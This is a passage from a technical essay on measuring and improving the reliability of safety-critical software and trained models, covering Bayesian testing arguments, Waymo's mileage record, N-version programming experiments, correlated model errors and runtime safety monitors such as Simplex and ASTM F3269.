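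Other evidence could justify such a belief, but Littlewood and Strigini find it too weak. Suppose a development method has produced an adequate product ten times out of ten. With no other information, the probability that it will succeed next time is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. A mathematical proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Putting several kinds of evidence together helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. (Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about running several versions of a program side by side, a subject for the next section.)

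In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by their conclusion of two decades earlier but reject a common reading of it. Other writers had credited them with proposing a fixed limit for software, often a PFD of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had not, and they call it absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of protection code and to an air traffic control network. Cheap computers had meanwhile made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the check for correct answers is reliable. A billion simulated hours give little assurance if there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out the situation that matters.

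### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, and Bayes' theorem lets them combine that knowledge with the test results. They give every possible failure probability a starting weight, called a *prior*, and then increase the weight of the values that fit the results well. Nobody can honestly supply a complete set of starting weights, so engineers have to make some up. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those invented weights.

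In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an expert needs to provide only one or two statements they can defend. The analyst then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the most pessimistic result.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system's PFD is below 0.0005 and will say nothing more. The worst case puts the 99% exactly at 0.0005 and assumes that the remaining 1% stands for a system that always fails:

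0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

This is more than 20 times the expert's figure. But a system that always fails would fail its first test. After 50 clean demands, the worst-case assumption is that the doubtful 1% sits at a PFD of about 0.02, where a system would survive 50 demands about a third of the time. The overall probability of failure on the next demand falls to 0.00057. An observer who started by treating every PFD as equally likely would need about 1,700 clean demands to reach the same probability.

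Most of that saving comes from the expert's initial 99%. If the expert had been only 90% confident, the same formula would give 0.0013 after 50 demands without a failure. No amount of testing brings the result below 0.0005, because the expert has said nothing about smaller values. The expert can remove this limit by stating a probability that the program has no faults at all. If that probability is high enough, a long record without failures can support a claim ten times stronger than the original. Stating such a probability may be reasonable for a short, formally verified program, but it seems hard to justify for a large neural network.

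A cautious method also needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. In 50,000 decisions, it makes two needless interventions and misses two necessary ones. If the log records only the total of four failures, an assessor has to guess the split. Salako and Muhammad show that even an apparently cautious treatment of such data can make the monitor look dangerously better than it is.

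### Does software have a failure rate?

All of this assumes that a program has a failure rate, which some engineers deny. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, part of a mailing-list argument, Tudor (2015) objected that software is not random and so has no "reliability". Littlewood (2015) replied in the same discussion that the uncertainty lies mainly in how software interacts with the world. Even Butler and Finelli, who doubt that anyone can measure very low failure rates, accept that random inputs make a fixed program fail at random.

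In a more detailed attack, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that the mathematics is valid only if every run has the same probability of success, which is rarely true of real programs. One of their example programs adds one to a counter on each run and fails when the counter passes 65,535. It would succeed 65,535 times in a row, which looks like excellent evidence, and fail on the next run. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a fault and fail the next day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, because none of the million shows what happens in the second hour.

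Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples misapply the method they are meant to refute. An analyst must first define a trial, including its starting state. If the counter keeps its value between runs, the runs are not independent, and no competent analyst would treat them as independent. In the other example, the date is an input, and four years without a 29 February are not a sample of the dates on which the program will run. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a textbook mistake and point to reactor protection systems, where demands may come a year apart and the method's assumptions are plausible.

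Ladkin, Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument in principle, because the frequency of wrong answers calculated in the first section is well defined for any fixed program and any fixed mix of inputs. But Daniels and Tudor are right about much of current practice. A programmer who knows about the counter can reset it, but an engineer who buys the program and sees only a clean log cannot tell that it exists. Ladkin agrees with them that nobody should simply look up a number of hours in the standard's table.

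Both sides also accept that testing cannot demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in advance. In aviation, they disagree about what should replace that demonstration. Daniels and Tudor trust rigorous development and formal proof. They point out that no airliner in passenger service has been destroyed because software written to the aviation guideline failed to meet its requirements. According to an estimate in another post from the 2015 discussion, critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour over hundreds of millions of hours in service.

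Littlewood and Strigini find the record impressive but observe that it is an informal statistical argument. It shows that past systems turned out well, but a regulator has to judge the next one before it flies. The record also leaves out accidents in which software correctly implemented a dangerous requirement. Daniels and Tudor themselves put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in this group. Specification errors endanger passengers as much as coding errors do, and tests that compare a program with its specification will not find them.

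Ashmore (2014) takes a position between the two in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case but probably not in all. For a designer, it makes sense to measure a failure rate for a function that resets after each demand and needs a PFD of 10⁻² or 10⁻³. Where the target PFD is far lower, it makes sense to limit the damage by design.

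### What driving mileage can show

In 2016, the research organisation RAND's report *Driving to Safety* calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/T rule, a fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below that average. Measuring a death rate near that level to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, and therefore driving about 8.8 billion miles.

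Prior evidence can reduce the test mileage needed to show that self-driving cars are safer than the average human driver. Zhao and colleagues estimate the required mileage using conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 90% confident before any road testing that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, the fleet must drive 69 million miles without a death to support 95% confidence that it is safer than the human average. The requirement rises to 144 million miles if their prior confidence is 80%. At 50% it is 273 million miles, so the prior evidence barely reduces the mileage needed.

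Waymo's robotaxis have now driven about RAND's shorter distance. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports the company's figures for 271 million driverless miles, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the current pace at 50 million miles a quarter. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

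Those two numbers imply about 185 crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance makes a count of 185 uncertain by only about 14% either way, so it cannot explain the gap. A biased comparison could explain part of it, for example if the human figures came from more dangerous roads. But a separate study, which TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes as independent, also found a large gap. Over roughly 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The mileage therefore strongly supports the claim that these cars, on the roads where they drove, had far fewer crashes than people do.

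It gives much weaker support to any claim about deaths. At RAND's figure, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles. The upper bounds for Waymo depend on how many there were:

| Deaths in 271 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Compared with RAND's human average of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | About equal |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.6 times as high |
| 2 | 2.32 | 2.1 times as high |

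Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human average. To show directly that deaths had fallen by 80%, as injuries apparently have, Waymo would need about 1.4 billion miles without a death. At the present pace that would take another five and a half years.

The argument that deaths have fallen therefore relies on data from less severe crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports an even larger reduction in serious crashes than in injuries overall, and it would be surprising if deaths had not fallen too. But this inference fails if the cars have a rare fault that seldom causes minor crashes and often causes fatal ones.

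An average can also hide a dangerous situation. In November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and ordered them off its freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.1% of the 271 million miles were in construction zones and that ten extra injury crashes happened there. The total would rise from 185 to 195, and Waymo could still report an 81% reduction. Inside the zones, its cars would have about 37 injury crashes per million miles, roughly ten times the human average.

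The miles also come from many versions of the software and from several cities. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained model or a new country as a change that may alter the failure rate, so old miles count for less. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean scenarios in the old surroundings replace only about 120 in the new ones, even though difficult situations are rarer there. At that ratio, a million clean miles on city streets would replace about 120,000 freeway miles, and probably fewer, since a car on a freeway meets higher speeds and situations that never arose in the city.

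## Combining unreliable parts so that the whole is reliable

Tests can support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of perhaps 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, but many safety targets are far stricter. Engineers often try to meet these targets by combining several moderately reliable parts. If two parts each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million demands. In the 1950s mathematicians worked out how much engineers can gain by combining parts that fail independently. Later experiments found that separately written programs do not fail independently, and trained models probably don't either.

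### Majority organs and relay networks

Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could give a wrong signal. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked whether a designer could build a dependable machine from such parts. His basic element was the *majority organ*, which has three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share.

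Suppose three copies of a circuit feed a majority organ, and each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3η²(1 − η), and the chance that all three are wrong is η³. Together these make 3η² − 2η³. The organ itself also errs with probability ε, so its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three copies of a component are each independently wrong 10% of the time, and the organ that takes their majority vote is wrong 1% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Triplicating the whole arrangement brings the figure down to 1.4%, and doing so again brings it to just under 1.1%. It can never fall below 1%, because nothing corrects the last organ's mistakes. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, likened this to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

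If the voting elements err at least one time in six, each round of voting adds more errors than it removes, and the output drifts towards being right only half the time. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proves that no arrangement of three-input elements can get past this limit, at least in circuits where each element feeds only one other. Below one in six, reliable computation is possible if the error rate is constant and exactly known.

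The construction that von Neumann could prove correct needed components that err less than 0.73% of the time. It also tripled the number of components for every step in the calculation, so a calculation of 160 steps would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them. His second scheme needs fewer parts. It replaces every wire with a bundle of wires and reads the bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of them carry a signal and as "no" if at most 7% do. With components that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. A machine with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 copies of each part to run for eight hours between errors. The scheme also has to scramble the wires between stages, because otherwise wires carrying the same error would enter the same component again and outvote the correct one.

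In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, Moore and Shannon (1956) proved that enough relays in the right arrangement make a circuit as reliable as required, even if each relay is very poor, as long as energising a relay makes its contacts at least slightly more likely to close. For example, four relays can be wired as two parallel branches, each with two relays in series. Current flows if both relays in either branch are closed, so if each relay is independently closed with probability p, the network conducts with probability 2p² − p⁴. If each relay fails to close 10% of the time and fails to open 10% of the time, the network fails to close 3.6% of the time and to open 2.0% of the time. Replacing each relay with a copy of the network reduces these figures to 0.5% and 0.08%.

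This scheme has no floor on its error rate because the contacts themselves do the combining, without a final voter, and the theory treats the wires between them as perfect. Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues report in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* that it also needs between 100 and 1,000 times less redundancy than von Neumann's scheme.

A familiar use of redundancy in computers is error-correcting memory, which relies on a kind of code that Richard Hamming published in 1950. A typical server stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any one wrong bit and to detect any two. This requires an eighth more memory, whereas voting among three copies would require three times as much. A cosmic-ray particle can flip several neighbouring cells at once, so chip designers assign neighbouring cells to different words.

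### Two out of three

In a plant, the parts are usually reliable and the voting device is much more reliable than they are, so engineers often leave the voting device's failures out of a first calculation. Suppose each level sensor on the tank from earlier sections misses a dangerous level with probability 0.01. With three independent sensors and a rule that any two can trigger a shutdown, the chance that the system misses a dangerous level is 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

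Two sensors can do better than three if a shutdown needs only one of them, but they also cause more false shutdowns. If each sensor also has a 0.01 chance of a false alarm, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Missed dangerous level | False shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two sensors, either can trigger | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
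| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Majority voting improves reliability only while each part is more likely to work than to fail. Beyond that point, a single part is more reliable. For the relay with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance of failure in the first year is about 0.0087, and two-out-of-three voting reduces it to 0.00023. But if nobody replaces failed relays, the trio lasts 95 years on average, compared with 114 years for a single relay, because the trio stops working at its second failure. Redundant systems therefore need regular tests and repairs.

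### The beta factor

The figure of 0.0003 holds only if the three sensors fail for unrelated reasons. A faulty batch, a shared power supply, or a technician who sets all three incorrectly can make them fail together. Engineers allow for these common-cause failures with the *beta factor*, β, the share of a part's failures that affect all the redundant parts at once. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β from features such as physical separation and differences in design.

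Suppose a tenth of the sensor's failures are shared. Its failure probability of 0.01 then consists of a shared 0.001 and an independent 0.009. Voting reduces the independent part to 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³, or 0.00024, but does not reduce the shared part. The total is about 0.0012, four times the original estimate, and shared failures account for 80% of it.

| β | Independent failures after voting | Shared failures | Total |
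|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00030 | 0 | 0.00030 |
| 1% | 0.00029 | 0.00010 | 0.00039 |
| 5% | 0.00027 | 0.00050 | 0.00077 |
| 10% | 0.00024 | 0.00100 | 0.00124 |
| 20% | 0.00019 | 0.00200 | 0.00219 |

With β at 10%, extra sensors can make the system at most ten times as reliable as one sensor. Going from three sensors to five, with three of the five needed for a shutdown, lowers the total failure probability only from 0.00124 to 0.00101. Keeping three sensors and halving β lowers it to 0.00077, so a separate power supply or a second manufacturer may be a better purchase than two more sensors.

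The more reliable the parts are, the more the independence assumption understates the risk of failure. For sensors that fail once in 1,000 demands, assuming independence gives a total failure probability of 0.000003, but with β at 10% the total is about 0.0001, roughly 34 times as high.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Three copies of the same program have a β of 100%, since every copy gives the same wrong answer to the same input. In the 1970s researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and the system uses the majority answer. They hoped that different people would make different mistakes. Some proponents also expected to spend less on testing, since each program could be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

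The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, evaluated 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task with one another. Before acceptance, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

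Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been tested on several million cases. They estimated that this represented about 20 years of operation, assuming one unusual radar event every ten minutes. Six programs never failed, 23 (including those six) were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

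But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the students' backgrounds did not explain the overlap. The programmer with the most real-time experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

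Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This oversight made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

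Knight and Leveson's experiment covered a single problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. They concluded only that the programs did not fail independently and that calculations assuming independence could be far too optimistic.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students criticized the result. They called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams worked in six programming languages, and of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

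In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA study with published failure rates. One critic had objected to the way they counted disagreements, so they recounted the votes his way and got identical results. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

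Their most important answer is that the UCLA group's six-language study did not report how often programs failed on the same input, which is the useful figure because a voter compares outputs. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, even when they are in unrelated parts of the programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) followed up the original experiment by examining the faults themselves.

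Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow point that failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs, found the same, using a development method close to UCLA's and with one of the critics taking part. When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, no one had tested whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures. But they cited a comparison of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused these failures, perhaps because people who design tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

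### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written in complete isolation can fail together. Imagine every program that competent people might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a program picked at random. If someone picks two programs separately, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

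P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise two programs fail together more often than p², even though their authors never met. The effect can be large, as this example shows for programs that all have p = 0.01:

| Which inputs cause failures | Two programs both fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, each defeating 1% of programs | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
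| A tenth of inputs, each defeating 10% | 0.001 | 0.0028 |
| 2% of inputs, each defeating 50% | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 1.25% of inputs, each defeating 80% | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Voting doesn't help in the third row, and it makes the system less reliable in the last row because most of the programs are usually wrong on the difficult inputs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. A designer should therefore look for methods with different weaknesses, which helps much more than having separate teams use the same method.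 For two-out-of-three voting, however, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods.

### What a second version still buys

Diversity improved reliability considerably in both experiments that tested independence. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, an 18-fold improvement. The programs' individual failure counts imply that the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if they had failed independently. In NASA's study, the figures were 0.6% and 0.02%, a 30-fold improvement. These results correspond to beta factors of about 6% and 2%.

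Combining parts works well only if each part is already fairly reliable. In an earlier UCLA experiment, single programs failed on 27% of the test inputs, and groups of three programs that voted on the output failed on 20%. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would still have failed on 18%.

A factor of 20 or 30 is valuable when the target is 10⁻⁴, but aviation needs far more. A designer who has two flight-control programs, each with good evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, might want to claim about 10⁻¹⁰ for the pair. That claim assumes the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption. Checking it would require observing how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as testing a single program to the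 same rate.

Two programs can also be used to detect faults, if the system has a safe response when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. The system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart, and the aircraft could still land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs gave different results. Neither system would detect a mistake that both programs shared. Knight and Leveson cite a finding that about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe had contained common faults.

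### Do trained models make the same mistakes?

Cost used to limit N-version programming, because three programs cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are again generating many versions from one specification. Designers can also combine trained models directly, for example by running two networks on the same camera image. In both cases, the gain in reliability depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

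Language models' errors overlap substantially. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong, so that models would not count as similar just because both are usually right. The errors were correlated, and more strongly between models that shared a developer or base architecture and between models that were individually more accurate.

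How often two models give the same wrong answer matters for redundancy, because comparing their answers can reveal a mistake only when the answers differ. If two models are both wrong on 100 questions and agree on 50 of them, the comparison will reveal mistakes only on the other 50. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

The link between accuracy and shared mistakes reduces the benefit of pairing the two best models available, which designers would naturally choose. Suppose two mediocre models are each wrong 10% of the time and share 30% of their mistakes, while two better ones are each wrong 4% of the time and share 60%. The better pair is still preferable, with shared mistakes on 2.4% of inputs instead of 3%. But adding the second model cuts undetected mistakes by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 3.3 for the mediocre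 pair.

Multiple-choice questions are a long way from camera pictures, so these results don't give a beta factor for object detectors. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning does carry over, though, and the runway-sign detector from the first section shows how. Its network was wrong in a quarter of rainy pictures (4% of the total) and in every picture with a low sun behind the sign (1%), or 2% of the time overall. Suppose every wrong answer is a missed sign, and the designer adds a second network with the same weaknesses, so that the pair misses a sign only if both networks do. Even if their mistakes in the rain are otherwise unrelated, the pair will miss

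0.25² × 4% + 1² × 1% = 1.25%

If the two networks had failed independently, they would have failed together in 0.04% of cases. Training the second network from a different random starting point would help in the rain, but not when the sun washes out the picture before either network receives it. Networks trained on the same pictures can also learn the same labelling errors.

A second channel with other weaknesses would do much more. For example, software could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the airport's "No Entry" signs. It would fail when the map was out of date or someone jammed the signal, but the position of the sun would make no difference. This is the kind of diversity that Littlewood and Miller recommend. (Combining several pictures from one network is a different matter, which a later section covers.)

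### Measuring the overlap before claiming credit

Before claiming credit for a second model, engineers should run both models on the same test scenes, drawn from the operating domain and with known correct answers. They then count how often each model is wrong alone and how often both are wrong. Here is an invented result for 10,000 independent scenes:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
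| Model A right | 9,580 | 220 |
| Model A wrong | 120 | 80 |

Out of 10,000 scenes, model A is wrong in 2% and model B in 3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 6 scenes, but both are wrong in 80. Model B is also wrong in 40% of the scenes that model A gets wrong, so adding it reduces errors by a factor of 2.5, rather than the factor of 33 expected under independence. The engineers can claim with 95% confidence that both models are wrong in less than about 1% of scenes.

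Engineers should count only the combinations of failures that defeat the system. If either model can stop a robot, the dangerous case is both of them missing a person. Engineers should also count separately for each difficult condition, such as rain or low sun, because a small average overlap in the models' failures can hide a complete overlap at dusk. Successive frames of one video show nearly the same scene, so counting them separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

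A test that finds no shared mistakes does not justify multiplying the two models' error rates. Suppose each model is wrong in 0.1% of scenes, and they are never both wrong in a test of 10,000 scenes. Multiplying gives a joint error rate of one in a million, but by the 3/T rule the test supports only an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. Supporting a bound of one in a million directly would take three million scenes without a shared mistake.

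If model A rarely fails, engineers can save effort by collecting its known failures and running model B on them. If B also fails on 40 out of 100, they can be 95% confident that it repeats no more than about half of A's mistakes. They can then multiply that share by a cautious estimate of A's error rate to estimate how often both models fail together. The 100 failures have to be representative of all of A's failures. Searching for scenes where A and B disagree would not produce such a sample, because it would leave out every mistake the two models share.

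## Adding a monitor, a backup or a human operator

Engineers can let a poorly understood part do the main job and add a simpler part that keeps the system within safe limits, instead of voting among similar parts. The simpler part only has to recognise when the system is approaching danger and bring it to a safe state, and this job is often small enough for engineers to analyse completely.

### The Simplex architecture

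Lui Sha described the general design in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a switch between two controllers that run at the same time, one high-performance and one high-assurance. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that engineers build the high-assurance controller with conservative technology, while the other may contain parts that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. It cites a similar scheme in the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup can do much less than the main controller. For a warehouse robot, for example, it may only need to brake.

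The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. The *safe region* therefore contains only the states from which the backup can still avoid an accident, and the switch has to happen before the system leaves that region.

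For the warehouse robot, this becomes a stopping distance. Suppose a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and a simple monitor applies the brakes if that distance falls below

d = vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a) + e

Here v is the robot's speed (2 m/s), t is the time the scanner, monitor and brakes take to respond (0.25 s), a is the braking deceleration (2 m/s²), w is the speed of a person walking towards the robot (1.6 m/s) and e is the scanner's largest error (0.1 m). The result is 0.5 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.1 = 3.6 m. If the robot moves at half the speed, 1.8 m is enough. If the response took 1 s, the robot would have to start braking at 6.3 m, so a slow monitor makes the robot much less useful.

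The formula does not include the neural network that steers the robot. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a major advantage, because a more complex main controller does not make the safety mechanism harder to verify, and nobody has to repeat the verification when the controller changes. The warehouse could install a retrained network and the safety argument for the brakes would still hold, whereas the old network's service record would be nearly worthless as evidence that the new one is safe.

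The argument does depend on the brakes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system moves, so that the original design no longer works. If wear halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², the safe distance rises to 6.2 m, but the monitor will still trigger braking only at 3.6 m.

### ASTM's version for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns the idea into a set of requirements, mainly for drones. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and the document's number is F3269. It calls the untrusted part the *complex function*. This can be a trained model, or a component from the car industry whose source code nobody will release. Four trusted parts surround it:

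- The *input manager* rejects impossible data and compares measurements with one another.
- The *safety monitor* watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- The *switch* passes on the commands of whichever source the monitor selects.
- The *recovery function* produces safe commands when the complex function does not.

The designer sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the monitor acts. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 m and climbs at up to 5 m/s, and that detecting a problem, switching over and stopping the climb takes 3 seconds. The drone could gain 15 m in that time. With another 3 m allowed for altimeter error, the threshold is 102 m. ASTM requires the designer to include every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

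If the drone passes 102 m, the recovery function may bring it back down and return control to the complex function, or it may keep flying the drone between the two limits. If the drone passes 120 m, the arrangement has failed. The designer should also prevent rapid switching between the two functions, for example by returning control only below 95 m.

The protection covers only conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. A monitor that can detect trouble in a gale is no use there if the recovery function cannot hold the drone steady, and ASTM forbids relying on the arrangement in such conditions. (A later section deals with noticing that conditions have drifted.)

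### A system tested on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The computer repeatedly predicted how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit if it began that turn immediately.

Guardrails blends the two sets of commands instead of switching between them:

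command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, and the pilot flies normally. It rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup has full control. This gradual handover lets the aircraft fly along a boundary without the jolt of a sudden takeover.

In September 2024, test pilots flew 14 test points in five flights and tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft out of forbidden airspace and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The acceleration overshot its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real control system behaves in a more complicated way than the computer model. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the system sometimes intervened earlier than necessary.

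Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence. Even if they were a random sample of dangerous situations, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about 19%. A mathematical proof that the blended commands keep the aircraft in the safe region provides stronger support, but it applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. The g overshoots occurred because the aircraft behaved differently from that model. A human pilot also stood in for the complex function in every test. The proof does not depend on who issues the commands, but a network might push against the limits far more often than a pilot would.

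Auto GCAS, another system on the F-16, has a longer record. It takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it rescued a student who had passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, while cockpit warnings sounded and his instructor shouted over the radio. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes.

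Neural networks have had less testing in this role. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a network planned routes around other aircraft and a monitor could choose a conventional planner's route instead. The team included a deliberately defective network, which is a sensible way to test any monitor.

### What a monitor that misses 1% is worth

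Suppose a trained component produces an unsafe output 10⁻³ times an hour, and its monitor misses 1% of dangerous situations. Multiplying gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ missed unsafe outputs an hour. The result is correct only if the monitor's misses are independent of the component's failures.

In this invented example, fog is difficult for both:

| Conditions | Share of operating time | Share of the component's unsafe outputs | Monitor misses |
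|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Fog | 1% | 50% | 50% |

The monitor's miss rate, averaged over operating time, is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1%. But it misses 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 25%, of the component's unsafe outputs. The real rate is therefore 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, 25 times the original estimate.

Engineers can avoid the assumption by measuring how many of the component's own unsafe outputs the monitor catches. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1%, they need to test it on 299 representative unsafe outputs and find no misses. If the component produces unsafe outputs at a rate of 10⁻³ an hour, collecting that many in service would take about 300,000 hours. Engineers will probably have to provoke most of them in simulation, and then show that the simulated failures resemble the real ones.

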